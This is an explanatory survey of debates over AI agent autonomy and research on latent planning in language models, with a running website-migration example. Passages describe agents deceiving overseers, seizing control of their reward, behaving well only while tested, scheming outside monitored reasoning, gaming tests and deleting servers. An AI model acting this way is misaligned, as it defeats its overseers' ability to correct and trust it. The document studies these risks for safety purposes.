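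In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals to achieve in the world. Bengio and colleagues also propose safeguards against it becoming an agent, because they don't assume that keeping it disconnected from tools is enough to prevent this.

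One safeguard is to train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, so that it gains nothing by changing the world. Another is to ask only counterfactual questions. Suppose a system earns a reward for accurate forecasts, and someone asks whether a bank will fail. If the public sees the forecast "yes," customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. The system could then score well by causing events instead of predicting them. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast removes that incentive.

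Scientist AI could also guard an agent built by someone else. Before the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the guard estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid s, a) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a limit that people have chosen. If the limit is 0.1 percent and the guard sees a 2 percent chance that deleting the old host destroys something important, the deletion doesn't happen. Unlike the verifiers that check formal plans, this guard doesn't need anyone to write out the rules of the domain. But it gives only an estimate, and a wrong estimate can let a harmful action through.

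The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that systems limited to giving advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act. The "want" in the title refers to the pressure this puts on developers and users, since a tool need not want anything.

Branwen argues that AI systems that only give advice will be less valuable than agents because a person has to read and carry out every recommendation. This slows the system down, so a competitor who removes that person gets more done. Branwen also expects advisers to be less intelligent, because acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, while an adviser depends on data that other people collected. Branwen doubts, too, that an adviser is safe merely because it can't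 act. It might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, for example, and people can misuse even a well-behaved one.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI's advice may favor giving it more autonomy. A good plan uses its owner's resources efficiently, and the AI is one of the most capable of them. So if a team asks an AI for the best way to move a website by Friday, the best answer may be to give the AI the passwords.

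Developers have behaved largely as Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want it. This mostly counts against the hope that everyone will stop at systems that only advise. A hospital or a government could still insist on an adviser for its own riskiest decisions. Advisers may not fall far behind agents, because language models learn a great deal by predicting existing text, which requires no action in the world.

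### Autonomy that depends on the task

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers have options between an adviser and an agent that does everything alone. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user, and they treat this as a separate choice from what the agent can do. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps asking for feedback therefore has less autonomy than a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised.

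Their five levels are named after the role that the user plays. Feng and colleagues illustrate them with a research report on the economics of AI, but they apply just as well to the website move:

| User's role | What the team decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The whole plan, the order of the steps and when to run each one | How to do the small jobs the team gives it, such as drafting a command |
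| Collaborator | Changes to the shared plan, who does which step, and when to take over the agent's work | A first draft of the plan, and how to do its own share, such as copying the files |
| Consultant | Answers to the agent's questions, such as whether email moves too, and any changes to the plan | The plan, how to carry it out, and when to ask |
| Approver | Which actions need permission, and whether to allow each one when the agent reaches it | Everything else, including how to test the copy and when to propose the switch |
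| Observer | Only whether to press the emergency off switch | Everything, including whether anyone still needs the old host |

The consultant and approver roles are easy to confuse because the agent leads in both. When choosing a time for the switch, the agent might ask a consultant what matters to the team, whereas it would pick 2 a.m. on Thursday itself and ask an approver for a yes or no. If it lacks a password, it asks either of them, but with an observer it has to find a way around the problem itself. An observer can read the logs but can't correct individual steps, so the only way to stop a bad deletion is to stop the whole move.

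Feng and colleagues think the operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, while the approver role suits tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. The website move involves both kinds of work. Their levels describe whole agents, but a harness can set different rules for different actions. A sensible team might just observe while the agent copies files to a test server, require approval for the DNS change, and delete the old host themselves.

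People were grading automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to assess companies' internal agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Regulators and carmakers use a similar scale for driving automation.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. The agent would need a new certificate if it were given a new tool, such as one that can change a database.

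They propose to measure an agent's autonomy by running it without help, then increasing the help until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. This test seems to undercut their own distinction between autonomy and capability. A bad agent that never asks for anything would get a low rating because it needs a lot of help to pass, even though in use it would act alone and fail.

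The main objection to adjustable autonomy is that the team's role may give it little control in practice. Grigorev, for example, was in the approver's role when he let the destroy command run. Someone who has approved 50 harmless actions may approve the next without reading it. Feng and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and add that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit a user who has stopped paying attention. The agent also has to recognize which actions are important enough to ask about.

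A lower level of autonomy does not always mean less danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single approval first. The two carry similar risks if the user just clicks "approve."

### Delegating the job and judging the result

Many developers find approvals burdensome and drop most of them. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this habit "vibe coding." He described accepting every change his coding agent proposed without reading it, and pasting error messages back in until the program worked. He recommended it only for throwaway weekend projects, but the reasoning behind it, that you may not need to supervise work if you can test the result, applies more widely.

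Speed is the most obvious reason to delegate this way. An agent that asks 40 questions during the website move and waits half an hour for each answer spends 20 hours waiting. Approvals also limit how many agents a company can run. If each agent asks ten questions an hour and each answer takes two minutes, one person can handle at most three agents, so a company with 300 agents needs 100 people to answer them.

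Whether an approval is worth its cost depends on what it prevents. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is a serious mistake, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, $L$ the loss if nobody does, and $c$ the cost of asking. Ignoring other effects, asking pays when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose 1 percent of an agent's actions are serious mistakes, a reviewer catches half of them, and each approval request costs \$10 in staff time and delay. Asking for approval is then worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than \$2,000. The agent would ask before deleting the only copy of a customer database, but not before renaming a file. If the agent improves until only 0.1 percent of its actions are serious mistakes, the threshold rises to \$20,000. The threshold is also \$20,000 if the error rate stays at 1 percent but the reviewer catches only 5 percent of mistakes, so careless review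 weakens the case for asking.

Feng and colleagues suggest that when a task involves information too complex for its user to understand, the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They consider this one of the few good reasons to build an agent that takes no input while it works. Another is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's mistakes can't affect anything outside.

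Judging an agent by its results can reveal harm too late to undo it. If the agent has deleted invoices, for example, a failing test can't bring them back. A test also covers only what somebody thought to check, and an agent trained to pass tests may have learned to cheat on them.

The formula has a similar weakness, because someone has to know $p$ and $L$ before the agent acts. Grigorev's agent had the wrong file, so the deletion looked much safer than it was. Broad delegation therefore makes the most sense where the team can undo the work and test it thoroughly. Both are possible when copying a website to a test server, but perhaps not when deleting the old host. The formula also treats mistakes as accidents, which would be wrong for an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

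### Systems that nobody should build

That possibility is central to the argument of Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in the journal *Science*. Their subject is long-term planning agents, which choose actions for how well they serve a goal far into the future. Such an agent may have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people could interfere with its goal. (Avoiding that interference would be an instrumental subgoal.)

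One argument starts with agents that learn to maximize a reward. If people can withhold the reward, an agent could get more of it by removing people from the process. In a simplified example, honest work earns the full reward 95 percent of the time, while an attempt to take control earns it only if the attempt succeeds. The agent does better by working honestly if the attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, but does better by taking control once that chance exceeds 95 percent. The chance can rise because the agent becomes more capable or finds a better opportunity, even if its aim stays the same.

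Cohen and colleagues don't expect testing to solve the problem, because an agent that behaves well when it has no realistic way to escape may be making the same calculation that would lead it to escape later. To find out, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, which could be disastrous. A sufficiently capable agent might also recognize the test and behave well until it was over. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley center where Cohen was a research fellow, describes the problem as how to govern systems that nobody can test safely.

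Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, whereas regulators usually let a company build a product and then test it before sale. They would also strictly control the resources needed to build such agents and, according to the paper's abstract, require developers to report relevant systems to the authorities. Bengio co-wrote both this proposal and the one for Scientist AI. The two fit together because a ban on dangerous planners is easier to accept if developers have something useful to build instead.

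The proposal's weakest point may be its need for a workable line between permitted and forbidden systems. Governments can limit the computation used to train a model, but a model can also gain planning ability after training, as GPT-4 did in the Game of 24 when researchers ran it inside a simple search procedure. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to regulate AI agents, makes this objection to rules based on computing power and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they can carry out autonomously.

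A ban would also needlessly deprive people of whatever the forbidden agents could have done for them if the danger turns out to be remote, or if less restrictive safeguards would have been enough. The case for a ban also depends on the assumption that a capable agent will plan for its goal over the long term, at the expense of what people want. Cohen and colleagues show why such an agent would be dangerous, but not that training a language model produces one.

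Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue for a different limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They contend that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. The most autonomous agent on their scale can write and run its own code without human constraints. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning systems reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing the report with other warning systems.

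The two proposals would forbid different systems. A very capable long-term planner that asks permission before every action could fall under Cohen and colleagues' ban but not Mitchell's. Mitchell's ban would cover a small model that can write and run any code without restriction, which Cohen and colleagues would probably allow.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument applies even to an agent with no goal of escaping, since an ordinary error can do terrible damage when nobody can intervene. But if risk rises gradually with autonomy, it is less clear why the limit should be set at full autonomy and not lower. A blanket rule would also cover agents confined to a simulation, where the case for human control is much weaker.

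### Microsoft's draft rules

Microsoft has proposed limits for its own models that draw on several of these positions. On September 14, 2026, it opened a six-week public consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's general aim as very capable AI that works on particular problems within limits, rather than an unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy.

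Microsoft's draft code of conduct takes priority over the policies of the business that deploys the model, and those policies take priority over the user's wishes. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that they must also fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) connects such rules to the worry that an AI might do something dangerous to finish a job.

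Several of the rules would affect the website move:

- The agent and the team agree on a stopping condition. If that is Friday at 6 p.m. and the move isn't finished, the agent may not continue without new authorization.
- It uses the fewest privileges it can, and shows people any lasting operation before running it.
- It doesn't take orders from files, web pages or other AI systems by default. If a note on the old host says to delete all backups, the agent treats that as information.
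- It may not expand its goal. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that any agents it delegates work to must accept limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions.

Under these rules, the agent would miss the Friday deadline if meeting it required a forbidden action. The draft still lets agents do a lot of work alone, so it is closer to adjustable autonomy than to a ban.

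Hennis describes Microsoft's draft code as a guiding ideal that doesn't guarantee how the company's models behave today, and notes that Microsoft was not yet using it to train them. Microsoft plans to use a revised version from 2027. The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis advises businesses to treat it as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and to test whether the models comply. Cohen and colleagues would expect such tests to work for today's weaker agents but fail for the stronger ones they want to forbid.

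### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about autonomy often share the same values but differ on how much a planner gains from acting. If it can learn nearly everything it needs from text and problems with checkable answers, people can keep it as an adviser and lose little except the time they spend carrying out its plans. If it has to learn by acting, Branwen's prediction that systems that act will outcompete those that only advise is much more likely to hold.

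The case for delegation depends on how long an agent can work before a mistake ruins the job, and on whether it notices the mistake in time to fix it. Requiring approvals is justified to the extent that people catch errors the agent misses. An agent could be unreliable enough to need supervision and still work too fast, or produce work too complicated, for anyone to supervise it well.

A ban on planning systems acting alone is easiest to justify if better planning leads them to protect their goals from the people in charge, and if tests can't reveal this in advance. A long record of good behavior would then be weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous agent could have the same record. If either condition fails, developers could give agents more freedom gradually as they prove reliable.

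## Whether language models look ahead before they write

If a model plans only in its written reasoning, a person or a monitoring program can check the plan before the model acts. If it also plans in its activations, the text may leave out important parts of the plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen connect this hidden planning to scheming, in which a model works toward a secret goal. Researchers have caught models scheming in tests by reading their written reasoning, but this wouldn't work on a model that schemed without writing anything down.

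A model's account of its own thinking can be wrong even about simple things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and then explain how it did so. It described carrying the 1, as taught in school. When the researchers traced its activations, they found that it had estimated the sum, separately worked out the last digit, and combined the two. The example involves arithmetic, not planning, but it is a good reason to look for planning in a model's activations rather than rely on its explanations.

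### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the list has 5,120 entries. Components called attention heads let later tokens draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. If a model has already chosen a word it will write ten tokens from now, the hidden states should contain some trace of that choice.

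Researchers look for such traces by probing. They train a small predictor on many hidden states, for example to guess the last word of the line that the model is about to write:

$$P(\text{word} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts that word accurately on new texts, the hidden state contains information about it.

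Steering means changing a hidden state and watching what the model writes. To push a poem toward words like "rain," researchers can average the hidden states for lines that end in that sound, subtract the average for lines that end like "brick," and add the difference to a new line:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{rain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{brick}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Patching replaces a hidden state with one from the same model's run on a different text, and ablation sets part of the activations to zero. If the output then changes as expected, that part of the activations affects what the model writes.

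Probing alone can't establish whether a language model looks ahead, because a hidden state may contain information that the model never uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses three possible explanations for why a probe can recover options that a model didn't take. The hidden state may simply describe the surroundings, as a map shows every route. The model may have worked out where each option leads. Or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the options itself.

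Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* that probing can easily exaggerate foresight. They had four open models write 2,000 stories, and labeled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. But compared with predictors that used only the text so far, the probes were reliably better only for the next event. Much of the apparent lookahead may therefore be what an attentive reader could guess from the text. Steering with a probe's output changed the share of social events in OLMo's stories but not in Gemma's, even though probes predicted Gemma's next event at least as well.

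### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from a poem. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." It could have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme at the end, as the researchers expected.

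To trace the computation, the researchers built a more readable imitation of the model out of 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit," the model tended to end the line with "habit." They could also make the line end in "green" by adding a feature for that word. These changes worked at the line break but had no effect at the other tokens they tried.

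The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like," which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. After a first line about moonlight, the model normally wrote a line ending in "night," but when the researchers added "green," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they added "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time.

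These experiments are strong evidence that the model sometimes plans a line, but they don't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, outside researchers can't repeat the work and have turned to open models.

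### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of latent planning on the rhyme finding. A model engages in latent planning if its internal representation of a word or concept causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning). For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin," and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" after "is." But the model would have written "is" even without that representation, so this is not backward planning.

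In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant," but nothing favors "an" over "a" unless the model already has some information about the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a." Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes chose "an" where it was correct, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80 percent of cases.

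The researchers then looked for features that represent the upcoming noun. Turning off the "accountant" features made the model less likely to write "an" in cases where it had correctly done so. Multiplying these features by five in cases where it had been wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help.

The effect of the model's "accountant" features on its choice of "an" could have two simpler explanations than planning. First, the features might raise the probability of "an" directly. But when the researchers held all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it seems to pass through separate features for choosing the article. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. But it also planned in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left," where it had to continue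 with "is 1" and not "are 1," and few people would call "is 1" a single word. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog."

All this requires looking only one word ahead. Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning there. The largest model they traced rhymed about 60 percent of the time. It typically wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that track line endings became active, and the model used the first line to find the sound it had to match. Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to improvise in much the same way.

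Steering toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line changed the final word, and the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines written with and without steering, removed the last word, and had the steered model fill it in. The model supplied the new rhyme about as often in the unsteered lines as in the steered ones, so the earlier words in the steered lines had not made that rhyme more likely. A few couplets did show local preparation, such as a "night" feature that became active before the model wrote "in the night."

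Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan backward. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle exposes the same weakness. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. Reasoning models get a lot of that training, so it is risky to assume that they plan as little as the models discussed here.

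### Where the model keeps the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) compared the information probes can detect in a model with the information the model uses. It tested 14 models from three families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3.

In ordinary text, a probe predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than that baseline. They also did better than probes at the next few tokens, and this advantage grew with model size. Taken alone, these results might suggest that all the large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

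Patching led to a different conclusion. The researchers used pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear." While the model continued from "fright," they replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding one from the "fear" version. When the patch worked, the model wrote a second line that rhymed with "fear," such as "and hoped that someone would appear."

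In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer shifted the rhyme in 63 percent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was near zero at every layer. The table gives the share of samples that shifted when the researchers patched all layers at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
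| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In most models, the line break contains information about the rhyme that the model doesn't use. That information may be there only because the line break draws on the word just before it. Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Around layer 30 of 62, influence over the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break, and five attention heads account for nearly all of that transfer.

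The 63 percent figure comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the results for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. But the difference from the other models is too large to be due to sampling noise, and a separate steering experiment found the same pattern. Nobody knows why Gemma-3-27B differs. Size can't be the whole reason, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

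### Why another team finds planning in small models

A few months earlier, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, had reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning, their term for latent planning, a universal mechanism. Most of the disagreement comes from what each team changed and what it counted as planning:

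| Study | What the researchers changed | What counted as planning a rhyme | Which models did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the new line suits it better than the old line did | Qwen-3 models did the first part but showed little of the second |
| Ma and Rui | The hidden state at the last word or the line break | A patch at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
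| Maar and colleagues | The hidden state at the last word or the line break, whichever worked better | The new rhyme appears, and the words of the second line lead toward it | All 23, though weakly in the smallest |

The teams agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. For the other models, they relied on steering at the last word of the first line. An effect there is weaker evidence of planning, because steering at that word is much like changing the word that the model has to rhyme with. A model that looks up the rhyme only when it needs it would also respond to that change.

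Maar and colleagues have better evidence from testing whether the words before a rhyme make that rhyme more likely. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick." The researchers delete the first line and the final word, then have the model complete what remains. If it returns to the original rhyme more often than chance, the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. This happened with all 23 models. When the researchers steered models toward a new rhyme, the words before it predicted that rhyme about as well as the words in normal lines predicted theirs.

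This result conflicts with the couplet results from Qwen-3, but the tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so a strong push toward the rhyme could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Deleting the first line makes a small contribution easier to detect. That contribution could also come from just the last few words, since "the day and the" is enough to suggest "night." The result may therefore reflect the same local preparation that Hanna and Ameisen saw in a few couplets.

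The teams' results on "a" and "an" are compatible for a similar reason. When Maar and colleagues steered answers from one noun to another, such as from "eye" to "heart," the share of answers with "an" fell in every model. The smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an" without steering. Steering can strengthen a connection between the coming noun and the article that is normally too weak to determine which article the model writes. Together, the studies suggest that small models have a slight tendency to prepare for a coming word, while few open models set up a rhyme at the line break and then rely on it.

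*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. The model sometimes planned toward a wrong answer.

### How far ahead, and how many routes

How far ahead a model plans also depends on what the task demands. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a network. They compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes and measured how much the codes from before the answer reveal about the codes at each later token. Their measure is mutual information:

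$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if knowing $A$ doesn't help to guess $B$. If $A$ and $B$ each have two equally likely values and always match, it is one bit.

The measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens for the grammar but stayed high for path-finding. On short paths, the early computation was more strongly related to the second intermediate point than to the first, as one would expect if the model were working backward from the goal.

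Each network had two correct paths and a decoy. When the model took one correct path, its early computation still contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy, 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.45 times as much on long ones. This could mean that the model compares routes before choosing, or that it has a good map of the network. *Before the Choice* describes this ambiguity. The study measured associations and did not intervene on the stored routes, so it can't show which explanation is right.

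A model can also satisfy a distant requirement without choosing its words early. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses prompts that ask for a sentence of a set length with a set last word, such as ten words ending in "telescope." For lengths of up to ten words, the model almost always got the length exactly right. The researchers trace this to attention heads they call countdown heads. A model that tracks how many words remain can start working toward "telescope" near the end, without composing the whole sentence in advance.

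### Lookahead in a chess network

Some of the clearest evidence of learned lookahead comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers removed the search, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

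The researchers tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network foresees the checkmate, h4 should affect its choice of first move. Patching the square where the third move lands reduced the chance of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 percent. Patching most other squares had far less effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy, while a probe of an untrained copy predicted the landing square with 15 percent accuracy.

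In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play. This look-ahead behavior depends heavily on the position.

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose a bad move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers favored the winning move but the later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The lookahead was working, but the later layers were biased toward safe play. When the researchers steered the network against this bias, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

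Jenner and colleagues caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their results. Leela's network learned by imitating the results of tree search, so its training rewarded lookahead directly. It also receives the entire board as input and solves only one kind of problem. Still, the study shows that a neural network can learn to look several moves ahead within a single pass.

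### How much planning can stay hidden

People who monitor written reasoning most need to know whether a model can work out a long plan without writing it down. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this in *The Depth Ceiling* with Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle. The model had to name the first step toward the goal immediately. A small model trained from scratch learned to solve paths of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because any score reliably above chance counted as success.

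Models that learned on five-step paths could handle up to eight steps when tested later, so finding the method was harder than using it. Models allowed to write out the path from the goal back to the start solved twenty-step paths after only 20 training updates. The limit on steps that models don't write out isn't fixed. The paper cites earlier work in which small models learned at least 15 such steps because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones.

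Probes of written reasoning also suggest that hidden planning is short-range. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a model's hidden states contain its final answer. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90 percent. On easier questions, probes found a rough hint of the answer from the start. On problems that need many dependent steps, the model therefore seems to work out the answer as it writes, so the text should help readers follow its reasoning.

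These limits apply to what a model can do before it writes the next token. A model makes thousands of passes to write a long answer, and later passes can use the hidden states from earlier ones, so it could in principle build up a plan gradually while writing harmless-looking text. None of these experiments tests for that. A model can also choose an answer before writing the reasoning that justifies it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which a prompt biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalized it.

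The experiments on activations cover single words, lines of verse, story events and short paths, mostly in open models with at most 70 billion parameters. None tested the strongest systems of 2026 on a project that takes days. For the website move, a comparable finding would be that on Monday the agent already represents shutting down the old host, and that this representation causes it to make a backup on Tuesday. No single word corresponds to that plan, so researchers can't simply look for it with the methods that found "rabbit" and "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backward from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation. They know of little work that has tried this, and the tools they used are scarce for large open models.

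## Whether plans survive long tasks

A plan that the website agent makes on Monday, in writing or in its activations, helps only if the agent is still following it on Friday. A long task gives an agent many chances to make mistakes, and one bad mistake can make the whole task fail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of how long a task an agent can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than taking any single step.

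### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. The chance that every step so far has succeeded drops below one half at step 69.

An agent can also notice its errors and fix them. If $e$ is the chance of an error at each step and $r$ is the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do damage, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

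$$P = \big(1 - e(1 - r)\big)^n$$

With a 1 percent error rate, an agent that repairs nine errors in ten completes the 100-step job about 90 percent of the time. The same formula gives these results for longer jobs:

| Steps | No repairs | Repairs 9 errors in 10 | Repairs 99 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If an agent cuts its rate of unrepaired errors to a tenth, it can do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. So an agent can learn to handle much longer jobs by noticing and fixing more of its mistakes, even if it gets no better at individual steps.

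Real errors aren't independent, though, because they often share a cause. Once Grigorev's agent was working from the wrong server file, every decision that relied on the file was suspect. Errors also differ in severity. Some can't be repaired, and some hardly matter. The error rate can also change during a job, as the agent learns how the servers behave or loses track of its notes as they accumulate.

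Assuming that errors are independent can also make the estimate too pessimistic. Suppose half of all jobs are so easy that the agent never errs, and in the other half it errs on 2 percent of steps. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but the agent completes about 57 percent of 100-step jobs instead of the 37 percent estimated under independence, because the errors are concentrated in jobs that would probably have failed anyway.

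METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from something about the task, and trying again would not have helped.

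Hard jobs tend to fail early, so the jobs still running after several hours are mostly the easier ones. The failure rate per hour can therefore appear to fall even if the risk of failure hasn't fallen on any job, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent becomes more or less error-prone as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines what can be learned about this from METR's data. Its results depend on assumptions, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Repeated runs help to separate unlucky attempts from hard tasks, but the paper lists five possible sources of bias, including errors in the human completion times and runs that tend to fail together.

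### Steps, context and memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish a job's task horizon from context length and memory. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Memory is whether information from one step or session is still available in a later one. People often overlook these distinctions when they call any agent that works for a long time "long-horizon" and assume that it needs a longer context window.

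A long task can fit in a short context if the harness keeps summarizing what has happened so far. A model with a huge context window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot can remember a user's favorite airline across sessions without ever doing a long task.

The website move might take 300 steps over five days. A large enough context window could hold the whole record of the work, but the agent would still have to find the relevant line when it needed it. If the harness closes the session each night, the agent will start Tuesday without Monday's decisions unless something saves them, however large the window is.

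An agent can fail to follow an earlier instruction because the message is no longer in its context. For example, if a team tells an agent on Monday to keep the old blog archive, the agent may leave it out of the final copy on Thursday.

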